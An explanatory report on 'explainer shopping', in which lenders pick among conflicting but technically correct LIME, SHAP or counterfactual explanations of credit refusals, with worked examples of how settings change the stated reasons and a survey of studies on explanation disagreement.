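# Explainer shopping: choosing among conflicting explanations of the same automated decision

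## Automated decisions, their explanations and the party that chooses them

Explainer shopping means trying several ways of explaining an automated decision and reporting the one whose reasons are most convenient. It is possible because there are many methods for explaining what a predictive model does, and they can produce different reasons for the same decision. The problem arises mainly where a firm owes somebody an explanation. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the lender itself works out what those reasons were.

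*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of how two answers can arise. A model scores an applicant's risk of default, and a higher score is worse. Her missed payments add 3 points, and her recent credit inquiries, which are records of her applications for credit, add 2.5. Her short credit history and heavy use of her available credit add nothing on their own, but together they add 4 points. One accepted method, from the SHAP family described below, assigns 2 points to each of these last two factors, so the top two reasons are missed payments and inquiries.

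Suppose the lender would have approved her if the score had been 3.5 points lower. Another accepted method looks for the fewest changes that would have reversed the refusal. Fixing either the short history or the heavy borrowing removes the full 4 points, while clearing the missed payments removes only 3. This method therefore picks out the credit history or the borrowing, which the other method ranked last. Both explanations describe the model accurately, and the lender decides which one to send. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, if the borrowing figure were an error in her file, a letter about missed payments and inquiries would give her no reason to check it.

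Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, use "explanation provider" for the party that issues an explanation and "explanation recipient" for the person who asks for it. Here the provider is the lender and the recipient is the applicant; in hiring they might be a recruitment agency and a job-seeker. A regulator or outside examiner can also be the recipient.

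### What the methods report

A credit model uses the facts in an application, called features or inputs, to compute a score, such as the estimated probability that the borrower will default. The lender turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a procedure in which the lender accepts applications with scores at or below the threshold and declines those with scores above it.

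Explaining the score and explaining the decision are different tasks. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes a refused borrower whose bank slightly tightens its approval threshold. The borrower would now need both a smaller loan and a higher income to get approval, so the explanation of the decision has to change. The explanation of the score stays the same because the model has not changed.

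Some models need no separate explanation. A loan officer can read from a short scorecard how many points an applicant lost for each answer. Nobody can do that with a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, so firms use a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model has been built. Most of these procedures are local, meaning that they explain one person's result, not how the model works in general. Three kinds are discussed most often.

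Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME generates many altered copies of a case, runs each through the model and records the scores. It then fits a much simpler model, a weighted sum of factors, to those results, giving the copies closest to the real case the most influence. The simple model only has to match the complex one for cases similar to this applicant's, and may be badly wrong about the wider population. The output is a short list of factors with weights, some for the result and some against it. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts flu; sneezing and headache count in favour of that prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

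Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this applicant's score and a starting score. In Lundberg and Lee's account, the starting score is the model's average prediction, but it can also be the score of one chosen applicant whom the lender would accept. The average or chosen applicant used for comparison is the reference profile. To divide the difference, one can imagine switching the features one by one from the reference profile's values to the applicant's and noting how far the score moves each time. These movements depend on the order of the switches. In the opening example, whichever of short history and heavy borrowing is switched later appears to cause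 the entire 4-point rise. SHAP averages over all the orders, so each is assigned 2 points.

LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, which score each input for its influence on one output. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions and gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Such an explanation reveals nothing about the model's inner workings. Other counterfactuals may also be true of the same decision, since a smaller loan or a longer employment record might have changed it too. Wachter and colleagues thought that giving people several counterfactuals would often help them more than giving only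 the nearest.

People tend to read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who learns that she would get her loan if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also get her the loan and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that the bank would advise similar applicants in the same way. If the bank's model is irregular enough, all three assumptions can be wrong even though the counterfactual was correct.

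Attributions and counterfactuals also serve different purposes. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare counterfactuals with the lists of principal reasons that American lenders send applicants. A list of principal reasons works more like a justification, since it tells the applicant what counted against her, including things she cannot change. A counterfactual works as advice, and the easiest way for her to get approved may not involve the factor that counted most against her. Barocas and colleagues find no natural way to choose between the two, and they add that people who use either one seldom discuss the choice or even notice making it.

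### Where the choice enters

The explanation method is the most visible thing a provider can change, and it may also be the riskiest to change from one applicant to the next. Goethals and colleagues observe that a chart of weighted factors looks nothing like a counterfactual sentence, so the switch could attract attention. A refusal letter that reduces either explanation to a few phrases hides the switch.

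The settings within each method draw less notice. Whoever runs LIME has to decide how wide the neighbourhood around the applicant should be and how many altered copies to generate. For a counterfactual, someone must define a small change, which means deciding how much income is equivalent to a year in the same job. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that derives a figure of $5,000 from its data and a competitor that derives $10,000; the two could give the same applicant different advice. SHAP's results depend heavily on the reference profile. If a lender compares a refused woman with all applicants, SHAP can attribute part of the gap between her score and the reference score to her sex, but it cannot do so if the lender compares her only with other women, because they are all the same sex.

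Explanations can also vary by chance, because many of these procedures work from random samples, and a number called the random seed determines which samples they draw. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who was refused. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run on the same model and application ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. A provider who dislikes the first result can run the program again. Some counterfactual programs return several alternatives at once, so the user can choose among them without a rerun.

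The last thing a provider can choose is the model itself. A lender's data scientists can usually train several models that predict default about equally well but in different ways, so the same refusal comes with different reasons depending on the model. Unlike the other choices, this one has to be made before the decision, because a truthful explanation must describe the model that refused the applicant. The lender can compare the reasons that each candidate model tends to produce before it puts one into service, or when it next retrains. The department that writes the explanations may have no say in the choice of model, which is why Goethals and colleagues concentrate on what a provider can do without changing the model.

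### What counts as explainer shopping

In this report, explainer shopping means choosing an explanation method, setting or model after seeing which reasons it gives, because those reasons suit the chooser. A lender that adopts SHAP for all its refusals before looking at any results has not shopped, even if some of its letters later turn out to be convenient. Nor has a lender that looks at five explanations and sends the one the applicant can most easily act on. The second lender still exercises the same power to choose, and Barocas and colleagues regard even well-meant use of that power as a form of paternalism. Their example of self-serving use is a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to itself and lets the applicant assume that no better rate exists.

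Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, offer a plainer case. Bob, a fictional lender, refuses Alice a loan and generates several counterfactuals. One is that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, and another is that she would have been accepted if she were a man. Bob has said he prefers explanations with fewer changes, which favours the second, but he sends her the first. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted, so nothing in her experience suggests that Bob withheld anything.

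Bob did not lie to Alice, which separates explainer shopping from fabrication. A fabricated reason did not play the claimed part in the model's output, and an examiner who could run test cases through the model could in principle show this. The explanation a shopper selects is still "technically correct", in Goethals and colleagues' phrase, and would pass a check of its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's behaviour on the case explained. The distinction is less clear for the recipient, because people read so much into a correct counterfactual. A provider who knows that a true statement will mislead may do as much harm as one who invents a reason.

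The definition excludes innocent variation. Two runs of the same program can disagree, or two applicants with near-identical records can receive different reasons, without anyone having preferred one result to another. A provider may also send an unhelpful explanation because it knows little about the recipient's circumstances. Hinns and colleagues make a similar allowance for ties. When two counterfactuals score equally well under the provider's own rule, the provider has to send one of them, and doing so does not prove that it shopped. The practice is hard to police because an innocent letter and a shopped one can be identical word for word, differing only in what the provider looked at beforehand and why it stopped looking.

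### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Whether choosing among conflicting explanations does harm depends on who chooses and for whom. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict.

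An engineer debugging a model is the standard cooperative case. She is often both the provider and the recipient of the explanation, and she has good reason to look for explanations that expose faults because she wants to fix the model. If LIME and SHAP disagree about a prediction, she can look at both, try a third method, change the settings and inspect the model itself. Each method examines a different aspect of the model's behaviour, so a disagreement may lead her to a fault that one method would have missed. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that seemed accurate until LIME showed that it distinguished Christian from atheist posts partly by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either.

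A lender explaining a refusal knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, perhaps as discriminatory, so it gains from giving her one that leaves little to challenge. The lender also has the model, the data and all the explanations it did not send, while she has only one letter. Having a variety of explanations helps an engineer, but here it helps only the lender. Bordt and colleagues add that trust between people usually grows over repeated dealings, in which someone who gives bad explanations is eventually found out, whereas a loan refusal is often a single exchange.

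Real relationships fall between the fully cooperative and the fully adversarial. A bank may hope that the applicant will come back as a customer, and Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only to a degree. Even in an adversarial setting, the weaker party can benefit from seeing several explanations, because an applicant can then pick the one that fits her life, as Wachter and colleagues had in mind. Problems arise when interests conflict and only one side sees the alternatives.

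Researchers disagree about how much freedom that side has. Bordt and colleagues hold that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output, so an outsider has no objective ground for calling one plausible explanation more correct than another. They conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. Shanklin and colleagues accept that requiring explanations to be accurate leaves choices open, but argue that the purpose of an explanation can settle some of them. A refusal letter is meant to tell an applicant why she fell short of approval, which is a good reason to compare her with people who only just qualified rather than with the lender's best customers. On that view, a lender that chose the second comparison because it liked the result could be faulted for doing so. The same reasoning does not settle how to treat two factors that do damage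 only in combination, so the explanation given to the applicant in the opening example would still depend on the lender's choice.

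## Why explanation methods give different reasons for one decision

Exact formulas define LIME and SHAP, and two analysts who use the same settings will get the same answer apart from sampling noise. But the formulas do not specify the settings, and changing a setting can change which reason ranks first.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME searches for a simple model, g, that imitates the complicated model, f, for cases close to one applicant, x. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as choosing the g that minimises

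L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice means a cap on the number of factors g may use. When g is a weighted sum of factors, they compute L as

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies of the applicant's record. Each copy is a z, and f(z) is the score the real model gives it. The symbol z′ stands for the same copy in the simplified form that g reads, for example with "income in the applicant's range: yes or no" in place of an exact income, and g(z′) is the simple model's guess at the score. The weight πₓ(z) determines how much an error on that copy matters:

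πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the applicant and the copy, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy identical to the applicant has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. When σ is small, the weight falls quickly, so only close copies have much weight.

Changing the kernel width σ can reverse a LIME explanation, even for a model with one input. Suppose the input is the number of open credit accounts and the applicant has four. The model gives risk scores of 0, 2, 1, 0 and 4 to people with one, three, four, five and seven accounts, and LIME fits a straight line to those five points. If σ is 1, the people with three and five accounts have weights of 0.37 and those with one and seven have almost none, so the line slopes down by about 1 point per account. If σ is 10, all five people count nearly equally and the line slopes up by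 about half a point per account. The lender could use the first line to tell the applicant that she has too few accounts or the second to tell her that she has too many, and both lines are correctly fitted.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that the sign of a LIME weight can change with the width, and they produced such a reversal with a model trained on wine data. They also showed that all the weights shrink to zero as the width does. They therefore recommend large widths, and they consider the software's default satisfactory. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that at a width of 0.1 LIME gave every feature a weight of zero and so offered no reason for the decision.

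That default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns in the data. In his textbook chapter *LIME*, Christoph Molnar questions where the 0.75 came from and says nobody has a good way to find the best width. He advises trying different settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense. An analyst who follows this advice in good faith takes the same steps as an explainer shopper and differs only in why she stops.

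The accounts example used exact values, but by default LIME sorts each numerical feature into four ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that any two people who fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Two applicants with almost the same income can get quite different explanations if a boundary falls between them. The formula doesn't specify the boundaries, so someone has to choose those too.

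### The Shapley value and the reference profile

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which divides a total among the features that produced it:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The result, φᵢ, is feature i's share, and n is the number of features. S is a group of features without i, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every such group, including the empty one. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The value v(S) is the score when only the features in S have switched to the applicant's values, so the second bracket is the change in score when i joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i. The formula therefore gives the average over orders described earlier. With two features there are two orders, and each counts for half.

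A theorem explains much of the method's popularity. It shows that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that has certain attractive properties. For instance, the shares add up to the total, and a feature that never changes v gets nothing. But the theorem assumes v is already defined. For a credit model, somebody has to define it by choosing what to substitute for the features that have not yet switched. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) listed the definitions in use and found that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

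The simplest definition gives the features outside S their values from one reference profile, r. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley. Suppose a lender's risk score is the number of missed payments plus the number of recent credit inquiries, and the applicant has three missed payments and two inquiries. Switching a feature from its reference value to the applicant's changes the score by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are switched, so each feature's share is the applicant's value minus the reference value.

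Compared with someone who has no missed payments or inquiries, her shares are 3 for missed payments and 2 for inquiries. Compared with someone who has two missed payments and no inquiries, her shares are 1 for missed payments and 2 for inquiries, so the main reason changes from missed payments to inquiries. Explainer shopping is possible even when the model is a sum of two numbers that anyone could check by hand, if the provider can choose the reference.

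*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes choosing an appropriate reference as difficult and mentions a profile with every feature set to zero as a common option. In credit, that could be a person with no income, debts or credit history, and the lender may never have had such an applicant.

More sensible references can also conflict. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and trained a model that refused the riskiest fifth of applicants. They explained 400 refusals in each of five runs by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. In one version they picked the 50 at random from that group, and in the other they picked the 50 who most resembled the refused applicant in the features the model used. The leading factor differed between the two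 versions for 32% of refused applicants. The model's errors had less effect, since the leading factor changed for only 7% when they kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation.

One applicant, selected as a pronounced case, had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly drawn near-passers also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had any late payments. Compared with them, late payments contributed 1.87 to her score and card borrowing slightly reduced it. The near-passers who resembled her had all paid late but used only 27% of their limits. Compared with that group, card borrowing became the main reason, contributing 1.14. These applicants are simulated, so the 32% does not apply to any real lender, but the mechanism is the same as in the two-number example.

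### How the Wells Fargo procedure works

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, adapts Baseline Shapley for refusal letters. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later filed a patent application for the method. The lender picks a reference profile that the model would approve and calculates the difference between the refused applicant's log-odds of default and that profile's. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default. The lender then uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference among the factors, and gives those with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

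Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo write that their method works with any reference point. They describe a common practice of using values close to the best possible, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would have approved this applicant, which would help her most but would give each refused customer a different standard. In their own illustration, they set every feature at its 75th percentile. The resulting profile had a 1.6% chance of default, while the model approved anyone with a chance of up to 25%, so they were comparing applicants with someone far safer than approval required.

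The procedure also requires a choice about whether to merge overlapping features, because credit data often contain several measures of nearly the same thing. One simulated applicant had an 86% chance of default. With all ten features kept separate, the largest shares of the gap were 31% for the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue, 29% for the amount overdue and 26.5% for the length of the credit history. A letter with two reasons would have listed late payment twice. Nair and colleagues then merged the overlapping measures into five groups. Late payment now had 76% and credit history 30% (the shares exceed 100% because other factors counted in the applicant's favour), so a two-reason letter would have listed both. The merged version is more informative, but a lender that preferred not to discuss credit history could defend the separate version as a straightforward use of the formula.

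### Filling in absent features

Many versions of SHAP draw missing values from a whole population instead of taking them from a single reference profile. The marginal, or interventional, approach draws from everyone, whatever the applicant's known values are. The conditional, or observational, approach draws only from people who share those values.

Suppose a score depends only on late payments, and one applicant's late payments put her 4 points above average. The model doesn't use her postcode, but in the lender's data it predicts late payments perfectly. Under the marginal approach, late payments get all 4 points and the postcode gets none. Under the conditional approach, her postcode and her payment record provide the same information, so whichever is considered first gets all 4 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each 2 points, which lets the lender attribute half of the difference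 to a postcode the model doesn't use.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes progression on real data using only three of ten available features, and the conditional approach gave non-zero shares to the other seven. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found that it also gave a share to body mass index in a model of mortality that did not include it. They see a use for this, because a model can rely on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic that its builders left out. A lender that removed sex from its model can correctly report a marginal attribution of zero for sex, while the conditional attribution might be substantial. But the marginal approach is also flawed, because it mixes one person's values with another's. This can produce people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the model's scores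 for them may mean little.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right approach depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares more about the disease than about any particular model, and so should prefer the conditional approach. A refused borrower wants to know about the bank's model, and so needs the marginal one. Chen and colleagues tested the claim about borrowers on records from LendingClub, an online lender, by resetting each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order each method ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This experiment supports their view less than the argument about purpose does, because the result was close to inevitable. For a model as simple as theirs, the marginal approach ranks features by how much resetting them to the average would change the score.

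### Dividing joint effects

Even with the same model and reference profile, two methods can disagree about factors that act together. In the opening example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of available credit) add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Baseline Shapley attributes half of that increase to each factor.

The alternative is to change one factor at a time to its reference value, leaving the rest of the applicant's actual record unchanged, and note how far the score falls. Changing either the credit history or the utilisation breaks up the combination, so each is credited with the full 4.

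Shanklin and colleagues also consider the converse, a penalty that applies if either factor is bad. If this penalty is also 4 points, the attributions are as follows.

| Factor | Both needed: Baseline Shapley | Both needed: one at a time | Either enough: Baseline Shapley | Either enough: one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
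| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When both factors are needed, two-reason letters based on the two methods have no reason in common. The letter names missed payments and inquiries under Baseline Shapley, and credit history and utilisation under one-at-a-time replacement. The one-at-a-time figures count the joint penalty twice, so they add up to 13.5, although the applicant is only 9.5 above the reference.

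When either factor alone is enough to trigger the penalty, replacing one of them leaves the penalty in place, so the one-at-a-time method attributes none of the penalty to either. Both methods now produce a letter about missed payments and inquiries, and neither letter mentions the largest single penalty in the applicant's score.

Baseline Shapley gives the same figures in both situations, although the applicant can remove the penalty by fixing either factor in one and has to fix both in the other. The formula has no rule for whether to merge factors, but if the lender merged credit history and utilisation into one group, as the Wells Fargo procedure allows for related features, the group would get 4 points and be listed first in the letter in both situations.

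### Whether a faithfulness test can pick the winner

One way to choose among conflicting explanations is to test each against the model and keep the most accurate. Researchers have proposed many such tests of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues examine three in detail. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the applicant, and a higher score supports the decision being explained.

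Infidelity applies to a full set of attributions, φ. The tester makes random changes, I, to the applicant's record, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared errors. A lower value is better:

Infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a short list of named features by measuring how far the score falls when features are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the named features. A lower value is better because it suggests that those features are enough to support the decision. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester removes only the named features, and a higher value is better because it suggests that the decision depended on them. Removing a feature can mean deleting it or, as in the credit example, giving it the reference value.

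The table applies the last two tests to three possible letters in the case where both factors are needed.

| Reasons in the letter | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries (Baseline Shapley) | 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation (one at a time) | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit history, missed payments (neither method) | 6.5 | 7 |

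Baseline Shapley's letter does best on sufficiency. Neither method would have written the letter that does best on comprehensiveness. The result for infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. If each change replaces a single factor, the one-at-a-time attributions predict every effect exactly, and Baseline Shapley has an average squared error of 2. If the tester replaces all four factors together, Baseline Shapley is exactly right, and the one-at-a-time attributions have a squared error of 16. A provider can therefore look for a test that favours the explanation it prefers.

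Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts occur between more than one pair of tests. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features, in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and evaluate three explanations of the same output. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treat the two features with the highest attributions as the ones the explanation names.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
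|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different explanation first, so any two tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. This example is constructed, so it proves only that conflicts are possible. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared faithfulness measures on classification tasks with tabular data, the kind lenders use, and found that the measures did not agree there either.

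Shanklin and colleagues think the tests of faithfulness share one standard, whether a claim about the model is true, but apply it to different claims. They reject the conclusions that faithfulness is a muddled idea or that most of the tests are bad. A letter that names two factors might mean that the decision depended on them, which comprehensiveness checks, or that those two factors were enough to produce the refusal, which sufficiency checks. Neither the letter nor the word "faithful" settles which meaning is intended. In their terms, faithfulness is incompletely specified until somebody decides what the explanation claims, and then a test can give a definite verdict.

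They also show that the Wells Fargo procedure, which chooses the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley shares, is equivalent to choosing the letter that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation, an existing measure. A lender using the procedure could therefore truthfully say that its letters get the best possible score on a faithfulness test. A regulator would learn nothing new from this, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the letter.

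### Methods that are simply worse

Some explanations are poor answers to any question, so a method can't always be defended by saying that it answers its own question. The conditional approach can produce an extreme example. Exact incomes and balances are often unique in a lender's data, and if all of an applicant's values are unique, any one of them is enough to identify her. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole difference between her score and the average. Averaging over the orders therefore gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data produced this result. Smoothing the data helps, but someone has to decide how much.

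Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the default version of LIME handles linear models well and gives no weight to features the model ignores, but they also found that it can produce misleading results for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending. Nair and colleagues add that LIME will not work for refusal letters when the refused applicant and the approved reference are far apart and a straight line does not fit the model's behaviour between them. An examiner can object to LIME's explanations in such cases without first deciding what a refusal letter is for.

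Eliminating the bad methods still leaves more than one, including Baseline Shapley and one-at-a-time replacement. Both involve no sampling when the number of factors is small, ignore features the model does not use, and give exact figures. Yet the two letters they produced had no reasons in common. Sundararajan and Najmi favour Baseline Shapley because it has its own uniqueness theorem, but that theorem applies only once the reference profile is set, and it does not show why dividing a joint penalty in half is the right way to choose an applicant's reasons.

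### What the purpose of a credit notice settles

If an explanation's use has to determine its meaning, the refusal letter is a good test because its purposes are fairly clear. It should give the real grounds for the decision and help the applicant improve her record or correct mistakes in it.

The first purpose determines how to fill in absent features. A letter about the lender's model should not name a factor the model never used, and American rules limit the reasons to factors the lender considered. This rules out the conditional approach for this use, though it may be valuable to an investigator looking for hidden discrimination.

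The purpose also narrows the choice of reference profile. The official commentary on the American rules gives a comparison with people at or just above the passing score as one of its examples. This supports Shanklin and colleagues' case for a reference close to the approval line. The 75th-percentile profile in the Wells Fargo illustration is hard to defend on this basis.

But "close to the approval line" describes many different people. Sudjianto and Burakov compared two groups that had only just passed, and switching between them changed the main reason for almost a third of the refused applicants. One was a random sample, which holds everyone to the same standard, and the other was a sample of similar people, which gives the applicant a more realistic picture of what approval would take. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice of group as a matter of policy that the Shapley formula cannot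 settle. A lender that has satisfied Shanklin and colleagues' argument could still choose the group that produces the reasons it prefers.

Joint effects remain the hardest part. Dividing a joint penalty between the factors that cause it avoids counting the same damage twice, which makes sense if the principal reasons are the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap. It works less well for helping applicants correct errors, because halving the penalty can rank an error worth 4 points below a genuine problem worth 2.5. Yet Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend replacing one factor at a time as the general rule, since that misses a penalty that either of two factors can trigger. They conclude that a lender using Shapley shares should justify them, but they do not offer an alternative rule.

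One candidate, based on comprehensiveness, is to name the two factors that would improve the score most if the applicant fixed both. In the opening example, those are missed payments and either credit history or utilisation. Credit history and utilisation tie, so the lender would still choose which of them to name. If an applicant's file contained a wrong utilisation figure, that choice would determine whether her letter mentioned it.

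## How often explanations disagree and how practitioners choose between them

Constructed examples show that accepted methods can give different reasons for the same decision, but not that they often do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement between explanations, then looked for it in real data. Some figures in the final version, published in a journal in 2024, differ from those in early drafts.

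The data scientists came from three American companies in technology and financial services, and all of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers were not comparable, because LIME gives the weights of a simple model and SHAP gives shares of a total. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

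### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare only the top k features, ranked by the size of their influence regardless of direction. For example, two methods might explain the same refusal as follows.

| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (towards refusal) | Missed payments (towards refusal) |
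| 2 | Use of available credit (towards refusal) | Use of available credit (towards approval) |
| 3 | Income (towards approval) | Length of credit history (towards refusal) |
| 4 | Recent inquiries (towards refusal) | Income (towards approval) |
| 5 | Length of credit history (towards refusal) | Recent inquiries (towards refusal) |

With k set at 4, the measures give these results.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
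|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top fours, divided by 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same direction | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and direction | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings of all five features | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order | 8/10 = 0.80 |

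The rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Here the squared differences sum to 6, so the coefficient is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orderings.

The two explanations therefore agree by 25% or by 80%, depending on the measure. Rank agreement is especially strict because a feature that moves by one place counts as a complete miss. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that partly counts near misses, which would raise the 0.50 in this example to 0.69. None of the measures corresponds exactly to a refusal letter, which lists only factors that counted against the applicant. Two-reason letters based on these explanations would both name missed payments, but the first would add use of credit and the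 second would add length of credit history.

### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the shares by sampling. The other four use the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as an input changes. Vanilla Gradient reports that rate for the case, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradient × Input multiplies the rate by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a path from a reference profile to the case, then multiplies that average by the difference in the feature's value between the two.

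Krishna and colleagues applied these methods to six models and four datasets. One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Another was German Credit, a standard research dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. The other two contained news articles, with words as features, and photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more made little difference, so random variation between runs explains little of what they found.

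On the COMPAS data, with a neural network as the model, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Near-reversals can therefore happen with almost any pair, though this count doesn't measure how common they are. Feature agreement looked better, but the test was easy because two random orderings of seven features share, on average, 3.6 of their top five, which gives a score of 0.71.

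The methods also fell into families. Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different families disagreed consistently. This is expected, given their formulas. If an applicant has no missed payments, for example, Gradient × Input gives that feature a score of zero however sensitive the model is to it, while Vanilla Gradient may rank it first.

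Agreement was lower on the news articles than on the COMPAS and German Credit data. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 most influential words, about a quarter of a typical text, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Chance alone would give about 0.02, so the methods had a little in common. On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Both scored whole regions of a picture, such as the outline of an object. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Scoring larger units may make agreement easier, but this comparison can't prove it because the methods also differed.

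### Whether complexity makes it worse

Methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features can be ordered in many more ways, so two methods are less likely to produce the same order. The difference is partly a property of the measures, because ranks are harder to match exactly in a longer list. When they added two datasets, the larger with 128 features, and compared whole orderings, disagreement did not change drastically overall. However, LIME and KernelSHAP disagreed substantially more with the other methods on the largest dataset.

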